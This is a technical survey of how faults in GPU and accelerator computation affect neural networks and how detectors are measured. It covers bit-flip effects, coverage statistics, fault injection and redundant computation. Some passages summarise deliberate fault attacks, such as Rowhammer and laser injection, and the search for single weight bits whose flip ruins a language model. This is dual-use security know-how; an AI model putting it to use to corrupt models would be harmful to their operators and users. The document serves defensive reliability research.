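# Detecting injected faults in neural-network computation: overheads, coverage and the limits of detection

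## What can go wrong in a neural network's computation

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by doing a very large number of multiplications and additions. Many of the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, are set during training. The arithmetic mostly runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar accelerator chips. Fault detection means checking whether these chips calculated what the program specified.

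A fault is a physical or logical disturbance in the hardware or memory, such as a bit that flips from 0 to 1. Some faults arise naturally, from radiation or a defective circuit. Others are injected faults, which an attacker causes to change the network's output or a tester causes to check whether a detector works.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the outcomes of a fault using a scheme from the Open Compute Project, an industry body. A fault is benign if the output stays the same. The hardware may also correct a fault, or report an error that it cannot repair. In the remaining case, silent data corruption, the computation finishes with a wrong result and no error message. A detector raises an alarm when it finds such corruption, and an operator can then rerun the work or take the chip out of service.

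### Layers and tokens

A network consists of layers, and the numbers that pass from one layer to the next are its activations. A fully connected layer computes each output by multiplying every incoming activation by its own weight and adding the products. Suppose the activations are 2 and 3 and the weights for one output are 0.5 and −1. The layer computes 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. To compute all outputs for a whole batch of inputs, it multiplies a matrix of weights by a matrix of activations, as NVIDIA's *Linear/Fully-Connected Layers User's Guide* explains. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, one of the guide's examples, has about 16.8 million weights and needs as many multiplications for each input in the batch.

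A nonlinear step follows. A common one replaces every negative number with zero, so the −2 above becomes 0. Without such steps, a stack of layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication. The nonlinear step can also hide a fault. If a flipped bit had turned the weight 0.5 into −0.5, the sum would have been −4 and the output still 0. The checks that need the least computation rely on sums that a matrix multiplication preserves. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that comparable rules are difficult or impossible to define for nonlinear operations. It also cites an estimate that matrix multiplication takes between 42.8% and 96.6% of the running time of language-model workloads, so a detector that covers only the multiplications may cover nearly all of the work or less than half of it.

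*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes the two phases in which a language model runs. The first phase, prefill, processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and produces the first token of the answer. It also fills the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that represents the conversation so far. The second phase, decode, produces one token at a time. Each step takes in the latest token and the cache, and adds to the cache. An error can therefore affect later steps either by remaining in the cache, which every later step reads, or by changing a token, which then becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer.

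### What one flipped bit does to a number

Chips hold weights and activations as binary words. A common format in AI is bfloat16, which has 16 bits: one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and seven mantissa bits m. For ordinary numbers the value is

x = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × 1.m

where 1.m is a binary fraction between 1 and 2. The number 0.5 has sign 0, exponent 126 (in binary, 01111110) and a mantissa of zeros. Flipping one bit of it gives very different results depending on the bit.

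| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Exponent afterwards | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 126 | −0.5 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 126 | 0.50390625 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 126 | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 127 | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 62 | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 254 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) derives how the size of the error depends on which bits flip. A sign flip produces an error of exactly twice the number's size. A single mantissa flip changes the number by at most half its size, and even flipping all seven mantissa bits changes it by less than its own size. If the lowest exponent bit counts as bit 0, flipping exponent bit p from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ᵖ, so the factors are 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on up to 2¹²⁸. Flipping the bit from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor, so the error cannot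 exceed the original value.

The direction matters in practice because every bfloat16 number smaller than 2 in size has a 0 in its highest exponent bit, so flipping that bit can only raise the exponent. Those of size 1 or more have exponent 127, which the flip changes to 255, a code reserved for infinity and "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an undefined result. NaN tends to spread through later arithmetic, which makes it destructive but also comparatively easy to notice.

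At the other end of the scale, 0.50390625 is the next number above 0.5 that bfloat16 can represent. Ordinary rounding routinely produces discrepancies of about this size, so a check that tolerates rounding will have trouble distinguishing it from such a small fault. This is much of what makes detection difficult.

### Where a fault lands and how long it lasts

The effect of a flipped bit depends on where it occurs. Stored weights are used for every input, so a corrupted weight affects results until someone reloads the model. Activations last only until the next layers have used them, and entries in the key-value cache last as long as the conversation. Error-correcting codes, extra bits that let hardware repair or report a few flipped bits, protect much of this data in memory, but they do not check arithmetic. If a faulty arithmetic unit returns a wrong sum from correct inputs, the memory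 will store that sum without detecting an error.

A defect in control logic, the circuitry that schedules tasks and selects data, can corrupt many values at once. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in a cut-down model of a data-centre GPU with two processing blocks. Defects in control logic often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a block's output, mostly by leaving zeros in place of results. Defects in the arithmetic units typically corrupted fewer values each, but these units take up most of the chip's area and so account for most of the possible defects.

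In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) ran similar simulations on the design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU. In their examples, a defect in a tensor core (a unit specialised for matrix multiplication) produced 3 × 3 patches of wrong values, all with the same bit flipped. A defect in a general arithmetic unit left most results correct but occasionally produced a large outlier. A defect in a cache line (a small block of fast on-chip memory) corrupted an entire row of a matrix. Both groups modelled a defect as a wire stuck at 0 or 1, which is simpler than many real defects, so the patterns are probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

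Faults also differ in how long their cause lasts. A transient fault has a passing cause, such as a particle strike, and the circuit works correctly afterwards. A persistent fault comes from a lasting flaw in the chip. Tyagi and colleagues trace such flaws to manufacturing defects that testing missed, weak structures that fail early in service, and wear. Some persistent flaws show up only at certain voltages, temperatures or workloads, and engineers call the resulting faults intermittent. The damage can outlast the cause, as when a particle strike flips a weight in unprotected memory and the weight stays wrong. Recomputing on the same circuit exposes a transient arithmetic error but may reproduce a persistent one.

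### Processors that silently compute wrongly

Two reports from 2021, one from Google and one from Facebook (now Meta), describe processors that passed their factory tests and then miscalculated in service. Google's report, *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), describes a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines and attributes the errors to minor manufacturing defects. A core is one of a processor's independent computing units, and a server has many, so the share of cores that are bad is much smaller than the share of machines that contain one. The abstract adds that a defect may lie in one specific component, so a small change in the code can make a machine much more or less reliable.

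SRE Weekly's *Issue #273* highlights a case from the Google report in which one core encrypted data incorrectly but reversed its own error when decrypting. A test that ran both steps on that core would have passed, because the data came back intact, but decrypting the data anywhere else produced gibberish.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reports tests on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines, which found hundreds of faulty processors. In one processor, core 59 returned 0 every time it computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, but correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵². The software was computing the size of a compressed file, and since a size of 0 means an empty file, it skipped the file. Files went missing from a database, and the machine's logs recorded no error. The fault was repeatable, whereas earlier research had mostly treated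 silent errors as random effects of radiation. It appeared only for certain inputs, so ordinary testing can easily miss such a defect.

The problem looks at least as large in AI hardware as in these general-purpose processors. *How Meta Keeps Its AI Hardware Reliable* (Meta, 2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for radiation-induced flips in the past. It does not give the period over which faults were counted, so the figure is rough. Altenbernd and colleagues cite reports that Meta attributed six interruptions of a 54-day training run to silent corruption, and that Google had disruptions from it roughly every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models. These counts include only the corruption that somebody noticed. Newer chips still have the problem. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), which describes their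 work with AMD GPUs, Meta's engineers report that silent corruption grows with the size of the cluster and call it "the hardest to tame" of the new failures they met at scale.

### Faults caused on purpose

*SoK*, a survey for beginners (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compares fault-injection methods by their precision, cost and the access they need. Rowhammer flips bits in memory by accessing neighbouring rows very often, and is the only method in the survey that works entirely through software. Voltage and clock glitches briefly push a chip's power supply or timing signal outside its normal range, which is cheap but tends to disturb the whole chip. An electromagnetic pulse from a nearby probe disturbs a small area and does not require the attacker to open the chip. A laser can flip a single bit, but the attacker must first expose the silicon, and the better equipment costs tens of thousands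 of dollars.

Which of these a defender should worry about depends on where the model runs. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) lists the published attacks on neural networks that used glitches, pulses or lasers. Where the target is identified, it is a microcontroller, a reprogrammable chip or a small accelerator for use outside data centres. Someone who owns or steals such a device can use any of these methods on it. Outsiders rarely get near the hardware in a data centre, so memory disturbance is the more plausible method there. Researchers have already used it on models running on GPUs.

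In *DeepNcode*, Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) list attacks that make a network misclassify its input, attacks that extract the model, and attacks that plant a hidden trigger for later use. Most of the attacks they review flip bits in stored weights, and they assume the attacker knows the network's structure and all its weights and can choose which bits to flip. This choice is the main difference between injected faults and natural ones, such as those from cosmic rays, which strike bits at random. An attacker will look for the few bits that matter, and one who knows the detector will look for flips it misses, so a detector's success against random faults is weak evidence that it will catch deliberate ones.

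### Four measures of a detector

Coverage is the share of faults in a stated class that the detector catches. The class is stated because the same detector can do well on one class and fail completely on another. The false-positive rate is the share of fault-free checks that raise an alarm. Overhead is the extra time, memory, energy or chip area that detection requires, relative to running without it. Detection latency is the time between a fault and the alarm it causes.

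A check that has to allow for rounding compares two numbers that should agree and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases coverage by catching smaller errors, but it also causes more false positives from harmless rounding. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, set a threshold for bfloat16 matrix multiplication that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. At that threshold, the detector caught 304 of 400 single exponent flips (76%) and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest mantissa bits. A model that performed 500 checked multiplications per token would still produce a false alarm about every 2,000 tokens. Repeating the computation before acting on an alarm removes many false alarms, but it adds work and delays detection.

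Checking fewer operations reduces overhead, but the effect on detection depends on how long the fault lasts. A detector that checks a random tenth of multiplications has roughly a tenth of the overhead of one that checks them all, and it misses about nine in ten of the transient faults that each spoil a single multiplication. If a persistent fault spoils every multiplication, the detector will check a spoiled result after ten multiplications on average, so checking fewer of them delays detection but hardly reduces coverage.

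The same trade-off appears when operators test machines separately from the work they do. Meta's Fleetscanner tests machines while they are down for maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover the fleet. Ripple, also used at Meta, runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside live work and covers the fleet in days, but it takes time on machines that are also serving users. Testing before deployment avoids that interference but misses many defects. In one example in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), a few days of tests on newly installed machines detected 12% of the defective ones, and tests after deployment detected 29%. A machine that fails a test only after deployment may have been producing wrong results for weeks, and its operator then has to decide which results to recompute.

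## Choosing a fault model and measuring coverage

Coverage always refers to a particular class of faults, so building a detector starts with a fault model, which specifies where faults occur, how many occur at once, how large they are, and whether they are random or chosen by an attacker. Most published tests assume one random upset per run, many random upsets per run, or faults whose location and value an attacker chooses.

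### Random upsets and chosen faults

The assumption of a single random bit flip comes from the study of radiation. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) shows why testers can usually ignore a second flip. It takes an average rate of 0.057 flips per megabit per billion hours from field studies of computer memory. At that rate, a program that uses one mebibyte for one second has a chance of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ of one flip and about 8.8 × 10⁻²⁷ of two. For a model that fills 80 gigabytes for an hour, the same rate gives about 4 chances in 100,000 of one flip and less than one in a billion of two. A tester who injects one flip per run therefore loses very little, as long as flips are rare and independent.

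Defective chips break that condition, because one defect can corrupt many values. In the simulated GPU defects that Tung and colleagues studied, about half of 600 million corrupted values had turned into zeros and only 1% into infinities or NaN. The rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers, less than 40% of which were single-bit flips, and low-order bits flipped more often than exponent bits. The wrong values also recurred at regular intervals in memory. Testing a detector with isolated single-bit flips shows little about how it would handle such a pattern. Tyagi and colleagues also assume one fault at a time, but they mean one defect that stays active for a whole training run and can produce millions of wrong numbers.

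To model many random upsets, a tester sets a bit error rate, the share of bits that flip. This suits chips that run at reduced voltage to save energy, where timing errors become common (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *ReaLM*). In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) applied the approach to OPT-125M, a small language model whose weights they stored as 8-bit integers. They flipped 3 in every 10,000 weight bits, or well over 100,000 bits per trial. They measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity stayed at 100 or below in 474 of 500 trials and went higher in the other 26, reaching 6,442 in one.

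Liu and Chen then replayed the flips from some of the failed trials and found single flips that could cause the collapse on their own. The flips they traced were in weights that multiply an unusually large activation, about 6, while neighbouring activations mostly stay within 0.2 of zero. An error in such a weight does roughly thirty times the usual damage.

A model can survive 100,000 random flips and still fail after a single flip at the wrong bit, and an attacker who knows the weights can search for that bit. Liu and Chen cite an attack that ruined an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three flips. *SBFA* (2025) reports accuracy near zero after a single flip in several language models. The attacker may not need the exact model. According to *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026), flips selected on a language model also cut accuracy to half the fault-free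 level or less in image-and-text models built on it.

Coverage measured under one of these assumptions is a poor guide to coverage under the others. A detector that misses one weight flip in 1,000 has 99.9% coverage of single random flips, but zero coverage against an attacker who can choose one of the flips it misses. Injecting many random flips per run instead of one raises the measured coverage without any improvement in the detector. If a detector has an independent 50% chance of catching each flip, it will raise an alarm in 99.9% of runs with ten flips.

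The fault model must also specify which data faults can affect. Liu and Chen consider an attacker who flips bits blindly, one who knows the weights but not the defence, and one who knows both. In all three cases the attacker can change only the main weight matrices, not the scale factors that convert stored integers back into real numbers or any data the defence relies on. Because of this restriction, which Liu and Chen acknowledge, their results should not be read as covering a whole model. They cite other work that attacks the scale factors.

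### Which errors reach the output

Engineers also call benign faults "masked" because later computation removes their effect. A designer who knows which faults are masked can concentrate on the rest.

The most detailed evidence for language models comes from Huang and colleagues. They tested three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B) on 13 question sets covering reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming. In each trial they flipped one bit, either in an activation to imitate a computation fault or in a weight to imitate a memory fault. They ran ten trials per question, each at a random location, and compared the model's accuracy with that of fault-free runs.

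The average losses in accuracy were small. The largest for Phi on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, came from computation faults during the first token of the answer, which lowered accuracy from 84.00% to 79.35%, a net loss of about one right answer for every twenty flips. Faults in later tokens hardly affected the multiple-choice tests, partly because the first token determines the answer. Faults had almost no measurable effect on tests where the models scored close to guessing, but Huang and colleagues rightly warn against reading this as resilience.

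Language models consist of a few dozen similar blocks. Each has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Huang and colleagues found that errors in early and middle blocks tend to fade, while errors in the last three or four blocks have too little computation after them to fade. The fading is only partial. On ARC, a set of science questions, Phi scored 85.20% without faults, three to four points less with computation faults in the first 29 of its 32 blocks, and about five points less with faults in the last three.

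The differences within a block were larger. The worst place for a fault in the last block was the "down" projection, a matrix multiplication that compresses the wide intermediate result of the feed-forward part back to the block's normal width. Faults there lowered the BoolQ score by 7 to 10 points. The multiplication that expands the data beforehand was the most resilient. Huang and colleagues suggest that expansion spreads an error over more numbers and compression concentrates it.

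The position of the flipped bit mattered most. In float16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits, a flip in the highest exponent bit reduced Phi's accuracy on BoolQ to 62.79%, whereas flips in any other position left it above 80%. Among the formats compared, bfloat16 recovered worst, because its larger exponent field allows larger errors. Two flips in the same weight did slightly more damage than one, lowering Phi's average accuracy across all 13 tests from 63.97% to 61.92%.

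Averages can hide weak spots. Bit flips in the key-value cache lowered accuracy by less than one point overall, but in one test Phi's accuracy was 82.50% with flips in layer 8 and 73.33% with flips in layer 9. On one mathematics problem, faults in most steps of the answer had no effect, but faults in two particular steps ruined up to 10% of the runs.

Xie and colleagues offer another explanation for the weakness of the down projection. They injected errors into the integer results of matrix multiplications in OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. The most sensitive multiplications were the down projection (or its equivalent) and the attention output projection. Both feed into normalization, which rescales a token's activations using their mean and standard deviation. One very large error shifts both statistics and so changes all of that token's activations. These two multiplications tolerated many small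 errors but failed after a few large ones. The others tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, and were most affected by a moderate number of medium-sized errors.

The down projection's sensitivity to faults could be because it compresses the data or because it feeds into normalization. The output projection was also sensitive, even though it keeps the width the same, which suggests that normalization is the main cause. However, neither group ran an experiment that separates the two explanations.

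Studies disagree more about which blocks are most vulnerable. Xie and colleagues found early blocks more vulnerable. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, found the first layer most vulnerable in Llama3.2-3B, but layer 18 in one Qwen model and layer 24 in another. The methods differ a good deal. Xie and colleagues injected errors throughout a block at a set rate, Huang and colleagues flipped one bit of a float16 number, and Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the processor's registers. A designer who wants to protect only some blocks should probably test their own model rather than rely on a general rule.

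This evidence supports a detector that deliberately ignores small errors, at least where faults are random. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ApproxABFT*, injected random flips into image classifiers and found that most of them barely changed the sum of a layer's output matrix. Their detector starts a repair only when the sum deviates by more than a limit chosen to preserve the classifier's accuracy. That is reasonable if the operator cares only about accuracy, but it is not enough if the operator needs to know that a chip computed exactly what the program specified, or expects an attacker. The work on single-bit flips in language and vision-language models also concludes that accuracy loss does not fully describe how a flip changes the outputs.

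### Where to inject the faults

Real faults are too rare to test a detector with, so testers create their own. The most realistic way is to expose the hardware to radiation, but as Schirmeier and colleagues point out, this is expensive and gives the tester little control over where and when a fault occurs. A particular fault is also hard to repeat. Most testers simulate faults instead, and must choose the level at which to simulate them.

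A circuit-level simulator models a chip's individual gates or storage elements. It shows how a physical fault becomes a wrong number, but it is extremely slow. Tung and colleagues used more than three million simulator hours on 63 small test programs, none of which was a full language model. The designs of current GPUs are also mostly secret, so few people outside the manufacturers can run such simulations.

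In instruction-level fault injection, the program runs on a real GPU and a tool flips a bit in a register while an instruction executes. Altenbernd and colleagues flip bits in an instruction's input and restore the register afterwards, which confines the fault to that calculation. They chose this method for their training experiments because circuit simulation was too slow and faults injected by higher-level software do not spread realistically.

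The simplest method is to flip bits in a finished tensor, the array of numbers that a layer produces, or in the weights before a layer uses them. Huang and colleagues used this method, which added only about 10% to 15% to the running time. Khosla flipped bits only in finished matrix products. Such tests show how a detector responds to a given wrong number but not how often hardware produces that number.

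The level at which faults are injected affects which outcomes a tester can observe. Chai and colleagues injected faults into instructions on six language models. With one fault per run, 21.7% of runs either crashed or gave a different output. With eight, 85.6% did, and most of the increase came from crashes. Registers hold memory addresses as well as data, and a bit flip in an address often makes the program crash by accessing memory it is not allowed to use. A tester who flips bits only in tensors will not see these crashes. Crashes are visible without a detector, so an evaluation of a detector for silent corruption can leave them out, but an estimate of how often faults disrupt a service has to include them.

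Silent corruption was much rarer and depended heavily on which bit flipped. Flips in the low bits of a 32-bit register caused it in fewer than 1% of runs, while flips in the highest exponent bit caused it in up to about 24% of runs in the GPT2 and Llama models. Huang and colleagues saw the same concentration in the highest exponent bit with a different method and format, so this finding seems reliable.

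Injecting faults at the wrong level can reverse a conclusion. In *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack*, Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos (2021) added software fault detection to a set of programs and measured the benefit at different levels on simulated Arm processors. Tests at the higher levels suggested that it cut vulnerability by a factor of up to 3.8. When they injected faults into the simulated hardware and followed them to the output, the protected programs were up to 30% more vulnerable than the originals. Protection changes how a program uses the chip, and therefore which faults reach the software. These were CPUs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to GPUs, but a large improvement measured only in software deserves some suspicion.

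One compromise is to simulate the circuit once, record the error patterns, and inject those patterns in software. Tyagi and colleagues do this for training. Tung and colleagues propose a similar scheme in which the software first samples the kind of corruption (zeros, NaN, infinity or flipped bits) and then its position, using the frequencies from their simulations. This seems the best compromise available at present for random hardware faults, but the frequencies of natural faults are irrelevant when an attacker chooses which bits to flip.

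### Running the test and counting the outcomes

The tester first runs the program without faults, which engineers call the golden run, and stores the result to compare with later runs that have faults injected. The program must give identical results each time without faults, or the tester could mistake ordinary variation for corruption. Language models normally pick tokens partly at random, so Huang and colleagues made theirs always pick the most likely token.

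The tester then injects a fault, lets the program finish, and records whether the output changed and whether the detector raised an alarm. Checking that the fault really happened is also worthwhile. Chai and colleagues counted the flips made in every run, and Khosla confirmed that rounding had not erased small flips before they reached the detector.

Take an invented test with 1,000 injected faults:

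| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Output changed | 240 | 60 |
| Output unchanged | 50 | 650 |

The detector caught 240 of the 300 faults that changed the output, so its coverage of harmful faults is 80%. It raised an alarm for 290 of all 1,000 faults, or 29%. Of the 1,000 faults, 940, or 94%, did not lead to an undetected wrong output. Papers have used "coverage" for more than one of these quantities. For a detector, 80% is usually the most informative, with the 50 alarms on unchanged outputs reported separately. These alarms may be early warnings of a faulty chip or may just cause needless reruns.

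Schirmeier and colleagues describe a common definition that corresponds to the 94%:

coverage = 1 − F / N

where N is the number of injected faults and F the number that end in failure. They argue that it is unsound for comparing two programs, because it ignores how many faults each program will meet. A program that runs longer or uses more memory offers more targets. Suppose the original program has a million combinations of bit and moment at which a flip could strike, and 10% of them cause failure. A protected version has four million, of which 5% cause failure. Coverage has risen from 90% to 95%, yet the number of fatal combinations has doubled from 100,000 to 200,000. Schirmeier and colleagues recommend comparing such absolute counts instead, which amounts to multiplying F/N by the size of the fault space.

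Testers also change the denominator before the test begins. Tung and colleagues discarded locations in the circuit that their test programs could not reach, which in one case left 1,507 of 6,925. This saves a lot of simulation, but any rate per remaining location can be up to 4.6 times the rate per original location. When Chai and colleagues compare parts of a model, they count only the faults that changed the output of that part. When Huang and colleagues evaluate checks on selected layers, they use "coverage" to mean the share of accuracy loss that the checks prevent.

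A single coverage figure averaged over all bits is hard to interpret, even when its denominator is clear. Weighting Khosla's detection rate for each group of bits by the number of bits in the group gives a coverage of about 44% for random single flips in a bfloat16 number, compared with 76% for exponent bits alone. Reporting coverage by group of bits, and separately for one, two or more flips, lets readers apply their own fault model.

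### How many trials are enough

Suppose a detector catches all of 300 injected faults. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If it misses a fraction p of such faults, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so a miss rate of about 1% remains compatible with the result at 95% confidence. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a miss. A single miss in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

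Only trials in the stated class count toward the coverage estimate. If that class is faults that change the output, and one injection in five does so, 300 injections provide about 60 useful trials. Detecting the fault in all 60 still allows a miss rate of nearly 5%. If a tester divides the results by bit or layer, each group needs enough trials.

Testers can reduce the number by choosing their samples carefully. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, start from the fact that flipping the same bit can be harmless for one number and disastrous for another. For each layer and bit, their method divides the numbers in the layer into intervals within which the flip has a similar effect on the number. It then assigns injections in proportion to

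W × √(r(1 − r))

where W is the share of numbers that fall in the interval and r is a risk score between 0 and 1, calculated from how much the flip changes the number. The square root is largest when r is one half. Intervals where the outcome is nearly certain, whether harmless or harmful, therefore need few trials. The tester finally combines the results according to how common each interval is.

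This reduced the number of injections by an average factor of about 45 for activations and 11 for weights, compared with an earlier sampling method at the same target confidence and margin of error. Bires and colleagues' estimates were also more accurate than the earlier method's when checked against an exhaustive test of activation faults on one small image classifier.

These calculations all assume that faults occur at random. Random sampling runs few trials on rare numbers, so it suits estimating an average failure rate but not finding the worst case. An attacker may deliberately target those rare numbers.

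### Faults in the checker itself

A fault in a detector's own hardware can raise an alarm about a correct result. Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025) included this case in their tests in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*. They designed an accelerator that checks a whole attention calculation by comparing one predicted sum with the sum of the actual output, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 10⁻⁶.

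In each of 10,000 simulated trials, they flipped one bit at a random moment in a randomly chosen register of either the main circuit or the checker. Every bit was equally likely to be flipped, so the larger main circuit received most of the faults. They used the first attention layer of four language models with different hidden dimensions (how many numbers the accelerator handles for each token). They counted a false positive when a flip in one of the checker's running sums caused an alarm although the output was correct. The last column below, calculated from their figures, excludes these false positives.

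| Hidden dimension | Detected | False positive | Silent | Detected, without false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 96.94% | 2.66% | 0.40% | 99.6% |
| 96 | 97.56% | 1.99% | 0.45% | 99.5% |
| 128 | 98.45% | 1.25% | 0.30% | 99.7% |
| 256 | 98.87% | 0.62% | 0.51% | 99.5% |

Titopoulos and colleagues note that detection improves as the hidden dimension grows. The last column suggests that the check itself catches about the same share of errors at every size. As the main circuit grows, the checker makes up a smaller share of the hardware, so fewer of the random flips land in it and cause false positives.

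These false positives are a share of injected faults, not of fault-free checks as in the usual false-positive rate. If one run in a million has a fault, a figure of 2.66% adds fewer than three false alarms per hundred million runs. Rounding could easily cause more false alarms than that, but this test does not measure them.

When Titopoulos and colleagues injected between one and five faults per run, false positives fell almost to zero, although the checker was no more reliable. With several flips in a run, at least one usually hits the main circuit, so the output is wrong and the alarm counts as correct.

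They attribute the silent cases to rounding or to flips that produced invalid numbers such as NaN. In standard floating-point arithmetic, any test of whether NaN exceeds a threshold is false, so a simple comparison raises no alarm. A separate test for NaN would probably catch many of these cases with little overhead.

The three outcomes add up to 100%, so there is no category for faults that changed nothing. In Chai and colleagues' experiments, nearly four in five single flips were masked. The circuits and methods are different, but it would be useful to know whether Titopoulos and colleagues excluded masked faults or counted some as detected. They also did not measure whether the errors they detected would have changed a model's answers, so their figures measure how well the check finds wrong arithmetic, not how much harm it prevents.

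## Repeating the computation, always or only after an alarm

The most direct way to check whether a chip computed correctly is to run the same calculation again and compare the results. Engineers call this dual modular redundancy. If the two results differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. Triple modular redundancy runs the calculation three times and takes the majority result, so work can continue when one run is faulty. Because faults are rare, running twice and adding a third run only after a disagreement gives nearly the same benefit with less computation.

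Full repetition still at least doubles the computation, so designers have looked for ways to repeat less. Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, describe earlier designs that triplicate only a network's most critical layers. The designer has to run a large fault-injection campaign to find those layers, and then another to test the protected version.

### What a second run catches

The second run can use the same hardware a moment later (repetition in time) or different hardware (repetition in space). Comparing the results reveals only faults that affect the two runs differently, so this choice determines which faults the detector misses.

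| Fault | Second run on the same GPU | Second run on another GPU with its own copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Brief upset in an arithmetic unit | Detected | Detected |
| Defect that appears only in some runs | Usually detected | Detected |
| Defect that gives the same wrong result every time | Missed | Detected |
| Flipped weight in one GPU's memory | Missed | Detected |
| Weights already corrupted in the file that both GPUs load | Missed | Missed |

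A vote does not change the last row. Three runs that read the same corrupted weights will agree unanimously on a wrong answer.

Repeating a calculation on the same hardware would miss a defect like the one in Facebook's core 59, which got the same calculation wrong every time. Most defective GPUs seem to be less consistent. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. When they replayed the work that had originally raised suspicion, the error came back in anywhere from 100% of replays down to 10⁻⁶%, or one in a hundred million.

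Another group at ByteDance found the same inconsistency. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰. The rare wrong results were near zero, large with the wrong sign, or infinite. All the incidents they confirmed in production came from lasting defects, but none of these defects caused an error on every run.

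If a defect spoils one run in a million, repeating a spoiled run on the same GPU will almost certainly give the correct result, which will differ from the first and reveal the error. However, the low rate makes it hard to find the defective chip afterwards, because the operator has to reproduce the error. Zheng and colleagues estimate that when an error appears in 0.01% of replays, locating the GPU by replay alone takes nearly three times the computation of the whole training run.

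### Getting fault-free runs to agree

A strict comparison also requires two fault-free runs to give the same result, which GPUs do not guarantee. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. Starting at 256 and adding 1 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next.

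Zheng and colleagues found several causes of such variation in training. Some operations add numbers in whatever order parallel threads finish. A failed network card can change the order in which GPUs combine their results. Moving a job to fewer GPUs changes how the software divides the work. In one test, the difference between fault-free runs on 64 and 128 GPUs was larger than the change caused by a faulty GPU. Different models of GPU usually run different code for the same operation, so small differences between their results generally have to be tolerated when comparing them.

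On a single type of GPU, the software can remove the variation between runs. ByteDance fixes the order of additions and communications and reuses the same random numbers, which changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%. Any difference between two runs then indicates a fault. The software compares short fingerprints of tensors rather than whole tensors. Fingerprinting only the data that GPUs exchange took 4.3% more time, while fingerprinting the output of every GPU operation took 684% more. ByteDance therefore uses coarse fingerprints to narrow the search to a group of GPUs, and detailed ones only within that group. The system has handled 40 incidents. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

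Many training systems already repeat some computation to save memory. Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the network's output and its loss (a measure of how wrong the output is), and a backward pass, which computes gradients, which show how to change the weights to reduce the loss. These systems discard activations after the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass, so a detector can compare the two versions with little overhead. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, uses this recomputation and schedules the remaining repetition for when GPUs would otherwise be idle. It executes every operation twice with an overhead of 3% to 14%.

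Lei and colleagues also compare recomputed activations with the originals. They combine the values in each tensor with exclusive-or (XOR) to produce a fingerprint, in which each bit records whether an odd or even number of values had a 1 in that position. One flipped bit always changes the fingerprint, but two flips in the same position cancel out. Their system, AEGIS, also adds checksum checks on matrix multiplications, and replays a suspicious multiplication before reporting a fault. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, with an overhead of 0.86%. That is about one incident every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, close to the one every one to two weeks that Google reported for Gemini. After AEGIS was in use, other methods found only one further incident, although an error that every method missed would not be counted.

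### Checking a large network with a small one

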